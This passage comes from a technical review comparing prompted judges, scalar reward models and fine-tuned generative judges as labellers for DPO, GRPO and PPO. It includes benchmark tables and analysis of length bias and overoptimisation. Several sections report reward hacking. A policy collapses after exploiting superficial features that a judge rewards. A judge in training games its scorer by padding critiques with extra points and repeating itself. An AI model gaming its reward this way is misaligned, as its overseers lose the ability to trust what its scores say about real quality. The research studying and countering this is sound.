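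The rating prompt may explain why the prompted judge won here and the single rating lost in the checklist study. He and colleagues also trained policies on labels from six versions of the 70B judge's prompt. The simplest, which requested one rating for one answer, led to the highest average benchmark score, 43.5. A simple pairwise prompt led to 41.5, and a pairwise prompt with an explanation and detailed guidelines written for the task led to 40.3. Before training, the policy scored 34.0. Scores varied by more than three points across prompts, over twice the gap between the judge and the reward model.

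The poor result for detailed guidelines does not necessarily contradict the checklist study, because the judges used their criteria differently. The 70B judge applied all its guidelines at once while comparing two answers. The 72B judge rated one answer on one checklist item at a time and had programs to correct it.

He et al. also found that a single deterministic rating trained a better policy than the average of five sampled ratings (by 1.9 points) or a probability-weighted rating (by 1.4 points). This is surprising because finer scores should separate answers better. One possible reason is that two answers with the same whole-number rating are not paired, while averaging can turn a tiny, random difference between them into a confident label.

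### Fine-tuned judges added to the comparison

Later papers added generative reward models to the checklist study's set-up. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) built Rubric-RM from two fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter models, one that writes a rubric for the prompt and one that uses it to choose between two answers. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a similar pair, Rubric-ARM, improving the rubric writer and the judge in turn.

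Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) argued in *RIGHTDIFF* that a rubric written from the prompt alone can miss what separates two particular answers. Their judge first lists the differences between the answers and marks each as material or immaterial, with length and formatting normally immaterial. It then turns the material differences into a rubric, compares the answers on each criterion and picks a winner. They trained the judge first on 50,000 evaluations written by a much larger Qwen model, then with GRPO, where the reward was zero for a wrong verdict and equal to the judge's coverage of the differences in a reference list for a correct one.

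The table combines these papers' results on the two chat tests. Every policy started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and went through one round of DPO. The scores are win rates against a fixed opponent, and the last column shows them adjusted for length.

| Labeller | Type | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 51.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Single rating | prompted | 51.0 | 28.8 | 33.4 |
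| Four ratings | prompted | 52.8 | 33.7 | 38.7 |
| Checklists | prompted, with programs | 54.6 | 36.2 | 37.1 |
| ArmoRM 8B | scalar | 50.8 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| Skywork 27B | scalar | 55.1 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| Rubric-RM 8B | fine-tuned generative | 52.9 | 47.0 | 41.3 |
| Rubric-ARM 8B | fine-tuned generative | 57.8 | 47.1 | 42.5 |
| RIGHTDIFF 4B | fine-tuned generative | 53.8 | 45.8 | 41.6 |
| RIGHTDIFF 8B | fine-tuned generative | 56.4 | 47.1 | 42.5 |

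These figures come from several laboratories. Liu and colleagues say they took their baseline results from Viswanathan and colleagues. Chen and colleagues don't give a source for theirs, but their figures for the first five labellers match the checklist study to the decimal, and their figure for Rubric-RM matches *OpenRubrics*. If they copied these figures, as seems almost certain, only the two RIGHTDIFF policies are new, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave both the single rating and the four ratings. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the single rating to GPT-4o and describe the four ratings as UltraFeedback's "implicit reward".

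Copying published baseline scores is risky because evaluations can differ between laboratories. When Liu and colleagues tested the released checklist policy on InFoBench themselves, it scored 81.5 instead of the published 84.1, and the starting policy scored 76.0 instead of 78.1. Their own Rubric-RM policy scored 83.0, which is below the published checklist score but above the reproduced one. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on a variant of DPO, records the exact version of each benchmark's code and judge for this reason.

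Small gaps in the table are also within sampling error. A single win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points on AlpacaEval (805 questions) and 2.2 on Arena-Hard (500 questions). RIGHTDIFF 8B beat Skywork by 1.3 points on Arena-Hard and 2.3 on AlpacaEval, so the two labellers may be equally good. The gaps between the fine-tuned generative models and the prompted judges on AlpacaEval are much larger, with even the weakest of the four generative models leading the checklists by 9.6 points.

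Length explains much of that lead. Chen and colleagues say their judge resists rewarding length, but the length adjustment cut the RIGHTDIFF 8B policy's gain over the starting policy from 13.6 points to 6.3. Skywork's gain fell by a similar proportion, from 11.3 to 5.3. After the adjustment, the generative models led the best prompted judge by only 2.6 to 3.8 points.

The grader may also favour labellers trained on GPT-4's preferences. In the usual protocol for both tests, which *ComPO* (2025) describes, GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a fixed opponent. GPT-4 also produced the preference labels in UltraFeedback, which is part of the training data for Rubric-RM and of the Skywork preference collection that Chen and colleagues used to train RIGHTDIFF. Scorers trained on GPT-4's labels could therefore produce policies that GPT-4 Turbo rates highly, regardless of how people would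 rate them.

IFEval avoids this problem because programs do all the grading. On its strict measure, the starting policy scored 72.5, Rubric-RM's policy 73.9, Rubric-ARM's 76.0 and Skywork's 68.0. The checklist policy was level with the starting policy. Every labeller without criteria written for the individual prompt, whether prompted or scalar, made the policy worse. But the rubric models had an advantage on this test, because their training data included pairs that programs had checked for instruction following.

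Liu and colleagues also ran a medical comparison with their own baselines. On HealthBench, the starting policy scored 21.6. DPO raised the score to 22.5 with labels from ArmoRM, 22.7 with labels from RM-R1 (a generative reward model that reasons before giving a verdict) and 23.8 with labels from a Rubric-RM trained on scientific data. The ranking matches the chat results, but the three trained policies differ by at most 1.3 points and the Rubric-RM judge had subject-specific training.

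### Labelling again after the policy has changed

Xu and colleagues also ran iterative DPO, in which the trained policy writes new answers, the same scorer labels them, and training continues. This partly restores the feedback on the policy's new answers that a single round of labelling leaves out. The table compares one round with repeated rounds. The chat score is the average of four win rates, two from Arena-Hard and two from AlpacaEval. WildBench is a test built from real user requests.

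| Labeller | Chat score, one round | Repeated | WildBench, one round | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklists (prompted) | 44.1 | 46.0 | 50.5 | 49.7 |
| Rubric-RM (fine-tuned) | 48.6 | 51.3 | 53.6 | 54.0 |
| Rubric-ARM (fine-tuned) | 51.7 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.7 |

On the chat tests, repeated rounds improved the policies trained with fine-tuned judges about as much as the policy trained with the prompted judge, and on WildBench they improved them more. Those gains should have been smaller if the fine-tuned judges became unreliable as the policy moved away from its original answers. Rubric-ARM's policy was still improving after the third round. But three rounds move a policy much less than thousands of online updates do, and Xu and colleagues did not repeat the labelling with a scalar reward model, the kind of scorer that Guo and colleagues suspected of becoming stale.

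### A fine-tuned judge against its own teacher

None of the scalar reward models in these comparisons was trained on labels from the prompted judge it competed with. Skywork's preference data mixes several public datasets, with some labels from people and some from models. Its results therefore show how one reward model performs against one judge, but can't show what distilling that judge would gain or lose.

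Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran the closest offline test of distillation in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*. They trained a generative reward model, RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-32B, largely on GPT-4o's judgments and then compared it with GPT-4o as a labeller. GPT-4o judged pairs of answers from public datasets in both orders, with a written analysis. Yu and colleagues kept an analysis for supervised fine-tuning only if, in both orders, GPT-4o chose the answer that the dataset marked as better. For the pairs that GPT-4o got wrong or judged inconsistently, they sampled six judgments from the fine-tuned model and used DPO to favour the correct ones. Each stage used about 20,000 examples. The finished judge scored 92.7% on RewardBench, and GPT-4o scored 86.7%.

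They then had each judge label answers from the same policy, an unreleased internal model. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, the judge compared them in a knockout tournament, and the two best and two worst answers formed the pairs for DPO. A knockout makes accuracy more important, because the best of 16 answers has to win four matches. If each judge were as accurate in every match as on RewardBench, the best answer would win the tournament 57% of the time with GPT-4o ($0.867^4$) and 74% with the 32B judge ($0.927^4$). The true figures are probably lower, since answers from one policy are often harder to tell apart than RewardBench pairs.

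GPT-4o graded the policies on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark scored out of 10.

| Labeller | Overall | Language | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 7.20 | 7.61 | 7.41 |
| GPT-4o (prompted) | 7.40 | 7.95 | 7.68 |
| RISE 32B (fine-tuned generative) | 7.60 | 7.97 | 7.79 |

The policy trained on the fine-tuned judge's labels scored higher, even though the grader was GPT-4o, which one might expect to favour the policy trained on its own labels. The size of the lead is uncertain. It is 0.20 overall but only 0.02 on language and 0.11 on reasoning, and the overall scores can't be averages of the other two, because each policy's overall score is lower than both its language and reasoning scores. Yu and colleagues also report no repeated runs that would show how much of the lead is due to chance.

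The dataset labels could also explain the lead. The first stage of training used them to filter out GPT-4o's mistakes, and the second used them as the correct answers, so the 32B judge learned things it could not have learned from GPT-4o. Fine-tuning a judge on all of GPT-4o's verdicts, right and wrong, would show whether distillation alone can improve on the teacher.

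## Generative reward models used during training

In the offline comparisons, the fine-tuned judges labelled each pair of answers once, before the policy changed. The same kind of model can also score new answers throughout reinforcement learning. Mahan, Van Phung and colleagues (2024) helped to establish this idea in *Generative Reward Models*, with a judge that writes out its reasoning before its verdict. They trained it by DPO on pairs of one correct and one incorrect evaluation. Later developers mostly trained their judges by reinforcement learning instead, with a reward for each correct verdict. Rafailov and Lile, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, later wrote the scaling study with Raychev.

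In 2026, four groups trained policies using a generative reward model to score outputs during training. Only one also trained a policy with a prompted judge, and none of the four policy-training experiments included a scalar reward model.

### From verdicts on pairs to a reward for each answer

Most preference data consists of pairs, so most generative reward models learn to compare two answers. But GRPO needs a score for every answer in a group. Suppose the policy writes four answers to a prompt, A, B, C and D, ranked from best to worst, and the judge always compares them correctly.

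The simplest way to convert pairwise judgments into rewards is to compare each answer with a reference answer written beforehand. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave the policy a reward of +1 if its answer beat the reference and −1 otherwise. If A and B beat the reference while C and D lose to it, the rewards are 1, 1, −1 and −1, even if A is better than B. The comparison also becomes less informative as the policy improves. If an answer wins with probability $p$, the variance of the reward is $4p(1-p)$, which is 1 when $p$ is 0.5 but only 0.19 when $p$ is 0.95.

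A second method compares all the answers in the group with one another. With $K$ answers, each one's reward can be its share of wins:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[y_i \succ y_j]$$

The four answers then get 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, which give GRPO advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If a judge ranks A over B, B over C and C over A, the three answers tie. *CE-RM* (Hu, He et al., 2026) describes a variant that feeds the verdicts into Elo, the rating system from chess, and notes that the number of comparisons, $K(K-1)/2$, grows with the square of the group size.

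Tournaments need fewer comparisons but can rank answers unfairly. Suppose four answers, A to D from best to worst, enter a knockout that pairs A with B and C with D. A wins twice, C once, and B and D never. If the advantage depends on the number of wins, B gets the same advantage as D despite being second best, because it met A in the first round. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, used a double-elimination tournament, in which an answer leaves only after its second loss. B would then beat D and C and finish second.

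A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time, which avoids the conversion. Hu and colleagues trained theirs to score from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. The table compares the methods, using finishing places as rewards for double elimination and made-up scores of 8.5, 7.5, 7 and 5 for the pointwise judge.

| Method | Advantages of A, B, C, D | Judgments for a group of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 1.00, 1.00, −1.00, −1.00 | 8 |
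| All pairs | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 28 |
| Knockout | 1.51, −0.90, 0.30, −0.90 | 7 |
| Double elimination | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 14 or 15 |
| Pointwise score | 1.18, 0.39, 0.00, −1.57 | 8 |

A pointwise judge has to apply the same standard to every answer in the group. Hu and colleagues first tested this with a prompted judge, Qwen3-Max. The judge wrote its criteria either after reading the question and the answer, so they could differ between answers, or from the question alone, reusing them for every answer. Shared criteria raised its accuracy by 0.3 points on a benchmark with two answers per question, 1.0 points on one with four, and 1.5 points on one with six.

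### The cost of judging

A generative reward model writes its verdict token by token, usually after some reasoning, whereas a scalar reward model writes no text. If a judge writes 300 tokens per judgment and the policy writes eight 500-token answers to each prompt, scoring each answer separately adds 2,400 tokens to the policy's 4,000. Comparing every pair in both orders, to cancel position bias, takes 56 judgments and 16,800 tokens, more than four times what the policy writes.

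Wang and colleagues measured how long generative judges took to write judgments during the judges' own training. Writing took 95 of the 156 seconds in each step for a judge with 7 billion parameters, and 376 of 655 seconds for one with 32 billion. These times don't include any policy training, but they show how quickly writing time grows with the judge's size.

Some uses need only part of the ranking. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the two best of eight answers with nine comparisons, seven in a knockout and two among the answers that had lost directly to the winner. That would be enough to choose a preferred answer for DPO, but GRPO would still need rewards for the other six.

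### A prompted judge and its fine-tuned copies

Lai and colleagues used the same models as prompted judges and as starting points for fine-tuned judges. They used reinforcement learning on preference pairs to train two versions each of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. One version of each model was rewarded for every correct verdict, and the other only when the verdict was correct and its written reasons matched a reference explanation. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations, and GPT-OSS-120B checked whether the judges' reasons matched them.

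Each judge's verdicts were then used to train a separate copy of a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO, on prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Training used the fixed-reference reward described above. An answer that exceeded the reference's length by more than a set margin, between 40% and 60%, got −1 regardless of the verdict, which limited the effect of any bias toward longer answers.

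The table averages the published scores over two groups of tests. A program can check the answers in the first group, which covers competition mathematics (two sets), science questions, programming and following precise instructions. The second group has three tests of conversation and general requests.

| Judge | Checkable tests | General tests | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 57.8 | 47.4 | 53.9 |
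| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 57.2 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 53.7 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 55.4 | 66.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 56.0 | 64.4 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 55.8 | 65.2 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 57.0 | 69.5 | 61.7 |

Training with the prompted Qwen3-8B judge raised the average by 4.2 points, even though the judge was the same checkpoint as the starting policy. Lee and colleagues had found a similar result in dialogue.

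Training the judges on verdicts alone made little difference to the overall average, which fell by 0.5 points with the 8B judge and rose by 0.3 with the 14B one. The trained 8B judge produced a policy that was better at general requests but worse at the checkable tasks. Training on reasons as well beat prompting by 1.6 and 2.6 points, but those judges had the advantage of learning from explanations by Gemini 3 Pro, a far stronger model. Lai and colleagues give no error ranges, and the two mathematics sets have only 30 problems each, so differences of about a point in the overall average may be noise.

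### A judge that was accurate but harmful

Lai and colleagues also tried RRM-32B, a generative reward model from another laboratory. On three sets of labelled pairs it was almost exactly as accurate as the prompted Qwen3-14B. During policy training, the reward rose steadily under both judges. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on the downstream tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

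They attribute the collapse to the judges' reasoning. Both judges often chose the right answer for the wrong reason, such as its bullet points when its real merit was sympathy. A policy trained with such a judge can earn reward by adding the superficial feature. On human preferences from the HelpSteer3 dataset, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that did not match the reference explanation, against 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. On the other two datasets, the rates were 36.7% against 20.1% and 62.4% against 36.9%. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and also decided which reasons matched them. Human annotators mostly agreed with its decisions in a check of 53 cases.

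Lai and colleagues propose a stricter measure than accuracy: the share of pairs on which a judge gets both the verdict and the reasons right. Across the seven judges they used in policy training, this measure's correlation with the policy's average score was 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the set of pairs. For plain accuracy, the correlation was 0.22 to 0.38.

The low correlations for accuracy depend heavily on the one collapsed run, which used RRM-32B as its judge. The published scores for the other six judges give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Accuracy predicted policy quality fairly well among those six, but it did not predict the collapse, which matters more to a developer than a difference of one or two points. Six or seven policies are too few to say how reliable either measure is.

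The collapse doesn't show whether fine-tuning a judge makes it easier to exploit, because the two judges also differed in size and origin. The 8B and 14B families allow a cleaner comparison. Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone improved its accuracy but raised its rate of mismatched reasons on all three sets of pairs. On HelpSteer3, the rate rose from 40.0% to 46.9%, but the policy trained against this judge did not collapse.

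### Comparisons among fine-tuned judges

The other three groups tested only fine-tuned generative judges, so their results show which way of training a judge worked better but not how these judges compare with prompted judges or scalar reward models.

Wang and colleagues rewarded their judge for each correct verdict and added a bonus when its critique made the same main points as a human critique. For comparison, they trained a second judge on verdicts alone. They used each judge for 100 GRPO steps to train a policy distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The judges and policies all had 7 billion parameters. Four evaluators compared the two policies' answers to the Arena-Hard v2 prompts.

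| Evaluator | Judge trained with critiques wins | Judge trained on verdicts wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.7% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.0% | 37.7% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-Max (thinking) | 49.5% | 44.0% | 6.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 41.6% | 11.2% |

The same policy wins with every evaluator, but by 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro and by less than six with Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.5. Its answers were shorter than the other policy's, so a preference for longer answers can't explain its lead.

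Li and colleagues reproduced this method as a baseline and found a much smaller benefit. Their own judge, EnGRICH, also learned from human critiques. A helper model turned the critiques into lists of points a good judgment should cover, then wrote similar lists for pairs without a human critique. The team trained four judges from Gemma3-12B and used each to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 for 100 GRPO steps.

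| Judge | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Trained on verdicts | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| Trained with human rationales (RC-GRPO) | 83.6 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

Training with the first three judges produced almost identical policies, all slightly worse than the starting policy at following checkable instructions. EnGRICH's policy led on every test, but its lead of about two points on AlpacaEval is only slightly larger than the standard error of a single score. In Li and colleagues' accuracy tests, the unmodified Gemma3-12B averaged 63.1% against EnGRICH's 70.3%, but they did not train a policy with it.

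### A small pointwise judge

Hu and colleagues designed CE-RM, their pointwise judge, for use in GRPO. It has 4 billion parameters and was trained on about 5,700 preference pairs. During training, the judge wrote several sets of criteria for each question and scored both answers under each set. The reward for each set was the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer got the higher score.

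Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 into CE-RM made it a more accurate and more consistent judge. Average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 72.8% to 81.1%. When each model scored the same answer several times with fresh criteria, the variance of the scores was 1.42 for the original model and 0.44 for CE-RM, or standard deviations of about 1.2 and 0.7 points on the ten-point scale. Less random error should help in GRPO, which amplifies small differences between the scores in a group.

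The policy, Qwen3-8B, trained for 250 GRPO steps on Tulu 3 prompts. The two comparison judges were CompassJudger-1, a 32-billion-parameter model from another laboratory, and a version of CE-RM that wrote new criteria for each answer. Scores are from three parts of the Arena-Hard benchmark, and most have margins of error of one to three points.

| Judge | Answers per group | Arena-Hard v0.1 | v2, hard prompts | v2, creative writing |
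|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 66.5 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| CompassJudger-1 32B | 4 | 75.0 | 13.4 | 27.1 |
| CE-RM, separate criteria | 4 | 71.0 | 12.9 | 37.6 |
| CE-RM | 4 | 75.7 | 16.3 | 42.9 |
| CE-RM, average of four scores | 4 | 78.3 | 17.6 | 48.0 |
| CompassJudger-1 32B | 8 | 74.7 | 13.6 | 39.4 |
| CE-RM, separate criteria | 8 | 72.1 | 13.5 | 39.9 |
| CE-RM | 8 | 77.6 | 18.2 | 49.1 |

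CE-RM trained better policies than a judge eight times its size, which helps reduce the compute needed for generative scoring. The table also suggests a way to use fewer evaluations. A policy trained on eight answers per prompt, each scored once, did about as well as one trained on four answers, each scored four times. This takes eight evaluations per prompt instead of 16, but the policy has to write twice as many answers.

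The comparison should also have included the unmodified Qwen3-4B. Its scores are noisier, but averaging several of them reduces the noise without any fine-tuning. No policy in the table was trained on its averaged scores, so the results don't show whether averaging would have been enough.

### Scalar models in the accuracy tests

Wang and colleagues included scalar reward models when they tested judges on fixed pairs. Averaged over seven benchmarks, scalar models of about 8 billion parameters scored 65.7% to 68.7%, while generative reward models of 7 billion scored 57.6% to 63.4%. Generative models of 32 billion scored 70.1% to 73.0%, and a scalar model of 70 billion scored 71.8%. Small scalar models are therefore more accurate than generative ones of similar size and use less compute, and the generative ones catch up only when they are large and slow. The models also differed in training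 data and base models, so size and format don't account for all of the gap.

In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained reward models to judge whether a single response satisfies a stated principle, such as clarity or accuracy, and took the principles from written human feedback. These models could outperform a Bradley-Terry model trained on matching data. Like the seven-benchmark averages, this comparison measures only the reward models' accuracy, and RRM-32B's collapse shows that two scorers with the same accuracy can have very different effects on a policy.

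### A scalar model trained to replace a live scorer

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues bears directly on staleness, although they were training a judge rather than an ordinary policy. The judge's critique bonus came from GPT-5-mini, which compared each critique with a human one under a fixed prompt. Human critiques are expensive, so Wang and colleagues trained a scalar model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the question, the two answers and the judge's critique. MetaRM was thus a reward model distilled from the scores of a live prompted scorer, GPT-5-mini.

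They split HelpSteer3 in half and trained the judge in several ways. In one run, GPT-5-mini scored the critiques in both halves. In two others, it scored one half and MetaRM scored the other. One of these two runs froze MetaRM after its initial training, and the other updated it at every step with GPT-5-mini's latest scores.

The judge trained with the updated MetaRM did about as well as the one GPT-5-mini had scored throughout, while the one trained with the frozen MetaRM did consistently worse. Wang and colleagues also tracked how often MetaRM agreed with critique scores computed with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model. Both versions began at similar levels, and the updated one stayed accurate, but the frozen one gradually deteriorated as the judge's writing changed.

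Guo and colleagues explained their result without this measurement, which suggests that freezing a distilled model does more harm than distillation itself. The evidence is limited because GPT-5-mini still scored half the data in both MetaRM runs. In every run, the main reward for correct verdicts came from known labels, so only the bonus for good critiques depended on the scorer. MetaRM also had a harder task because it never saw the human critiques that GPT-5-mini used for comparison.

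In the same project, the judge in training learned to exploit its live prompted scorer. The bonus at first depended on how many of the human's points the critique covered, and the judge learned to write far too many points. Wang and colleagues switched to a measure that also penalises irrelevant points, but in longer runs the judge learned to repeat the same critique. They stopped this by adding an instruction to the scoring prompt to check for repetition first.

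### Picking the best answer instead of training a policy

Training a policy with every candidate judge takes a lot of compute, so some researchers instead have each judge pick the best of several answers from a fixed policy, and an evaluator scores the chosen answers. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) say in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* that separate GRPO runs would be the strongest test but would need several full training runs. They had GLM-4.5-Air write eight answers to each creative-writing prompt in Arena-Hard v2, and three fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-30B picked winners by knockout. Claude Sonnet 5 compared the winners with reference answers.

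The judge trained only on correct verdicts chose answers that won 55.6% of the time. A judge trained to imitate its own output after seeing human explanations reached 61.2%, and a refined version of that method reached 63.2%. With about 250 prompts, the two-point gap between the last two scores is smaller than either score's standard error.

The best-of-eight substitute tests whether a judge can recognise good answers among those a policy already writes, but it can't show how a policy behaves after thousands of updates. Picking the best of eight makes any answer at most eight times as likely, since an answer has to appear among the eight to win. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so it can turn a rare answer with a feature the judge overrates into one the policy almost always gives. A best-of-eight test could therefore miss a collapse like the one under RRM-32B. It also uses only the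 winner, whereas GRPO learns from the scores of the whole group.

Having a judge choose among more answers can still expose its consistent errors. Wang and colleagues had their two 7B judges choose among two, four and eight programming solutions from the policy. Without selection, 77.1% of solutions passed the tests. With the judge trained on verdicts alone, the pass rate was 76.3% with two options, 75.8% with four and 75.0% with eight. With the critique-trained judge, it was 77.0%, 81.0% and 86.0%. The first judge's decline amounts to only three or four of the test's 164 problems, but a judge that recognised correct code should have gained from each extra option.

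The size of a difference in this test may not carry over to training. On Arena-Hard v2, the same two judges' best-of-eight choices won 4.3% and 4.6% of comparisons with a strong fixed opponent, but the policies they trained were much further apart when compared directly. Part of this contrast comes from the opponent, which beat the untrained policy's answers nearly every time, whichever judge picked them, and so left little room for a difference. The *RewardBench 2* experiments likewise found that a reward model's accuracy predicted the quality of its picks much better than the quality of the policies it trained.

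## Experiments with a reference judge standing in for the true preference

Some researchers avoid the expense of human raters by treating a strong model's preferences as the true ones. They train smaller judges on this reference judge's labels, train policies on the smaller judges' rewards, and grade the policies with the reference judge. This makes it practical to check a policy every few steps and to repeat the run with judges of many sizes. But the results show only how well each policy satisfies the reference judge, and people may have different preferences.

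### How the design works

The design goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), from OpenAI. The researchers took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, and treated its scores as the "gold" standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised a policy against each one. The smaller model's score kept climbing, but the gold score rose and then fell.

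Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. Under PPO, this formula fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ determines how quickly the copy's errors reduce it. The gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. For example, if $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the score peaks at 1.36 at a distance of 2.7. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to a distance of 4.5. The same $\alpha$ fitted copies of every size, so larger copies did better only because their $\beta$ was lower, which let the policy move further before its gold score started to fall.

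The decline in gold score suggests that the copy makes consistent errors, which the policy learns to exploit. Random errors alone would not produce it. If the copy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, the expected gain in gold score is half the gain in the copy's score. More noise makes the gain smaller but never negative.

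The number of labels also limits how much a policy can improve. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a reference with 70 billion parameters and copies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of labelled comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons therefore raises the ceiling by only about a quarter. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, letting the policy move further without more labels adds nothing and risks exploitation. The theory assumes that researchers choose the pairs without knowing which answers are good. A live judge keeps labelling the policy's current answers, so this ceiling may not apply to it.

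### What a biased reference can distort

A reference judge with a fixed bias can still detect exploitation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a paper on training with rubrics, points out that such a bias shifts all of a judge's scores by the same amount. It can't make the reference's scores fall while the training judge's scores rise.

That argument covers only biases that stay constant. If the reference favours long answers and the policy's answers lengthen during training, the bias raises the curve by a growing amount. Comparing two policies is harder, because a bias may favour one of them. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) checks for this with two gold reward models, one built from Qwen and the other from Llama. The Qwen-based model scored Qwen's answers 0.05 standard deviations higher than the Llama-based one did. This bias is small, and the study's results pointed the same way under both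 references and under a separate judge.

The design also favours a fine-tuned judge over a prompted one. Fine-tuned judges learn the reference's preferences, and the reference then grades the policies. A prompted judge never sees those preferences, so any difference in preference counts as an error, even where people would agree with the prompted judge. When Lai and colleagues trained judges on ordinary preference data and graded the policies on separate benchmarks, training on verdicts alone made little difference. The three recent studies described below all found larger gains from fine-tuning, and part of the increase may come from the design.

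### Trained and untrained judges of short stories

Raychev and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B as their reference judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the better one. On held-out pairs, it agreed with the votes 79% of the time. They then used it to relabel about 21,800 pairs for training smaller judges, which had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each judge supplied the preferences for online DPO, which ran for about 460 steps. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts.

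The reference judge compared stories from different checkpoints, and Raychev and colleagues converted its choices into Elo ratings. A 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% win rate, and a 200-point lead to 76%. Ratings are comparable only among policies rated together, so the same policy can have quite different ratings in two of the study's comparisons.

In one comparison, the judge and the policy both had 4 billion parameters. The judge was either the original Qwen3 model with only a judging prompt or the fine-tuned version of it.

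| Judge | Peak rating | Rating at step 460 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, fine-tuned | 961 | ahead of the prompted judge's policy |
| Answer-only, prompted | 476 | behind the fine-tuned judge's policy |
| Reasoning, fine-tuned | 803 | 501 |
| Reasoning, prompted | 542 | 542 |

With the answer-only judges, the policy trained with the fine-tuned judge stayed ahead throughout, and the gap between the peaks corresponds to a 94% win rate.

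The result for reasoning judges depends on when training stops. The policy trained with the fine-tuned judge peaked under the reference judge at about step 320. Between steps 320 and 460, its reference rating fell from 803 to 501, while its rating under its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. The prompted judge's policy was slightly ahead at step 460, but this is weak evidence because that policy had been 163 points behind ten steps earlier. A developer would have gained a lot from fine-tuning the reasoning judge by stopping at the peak, but nothing by training for a fixed 460 steps.

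All four judges ran live during training, and none was a scalar reward model. The comparison therefore measures the effect of fine-tuning a judge to imitate the reference, with judge size and the policy's algorithm held constant. It doesn't show whether a scalar reward model trained on the same labels would have done better or worse.

### Answer-only judges against reasoning judges

Fine-tuning raised accuracy considerably. The 4B reasoning judge, for example, went from 60.0% to 83.2% on held-out pairs labelled by the reference. Reasoning judges were more accurate than answer-only judges at every size. But when all the policies were compared together, answer-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings.

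| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead at the peak | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 67%. Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. The intervals come from resampling the stored comparisons, so they don't include the variation from retraining each policy. Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further after their peaks, by an average of 130 points compared with 60.

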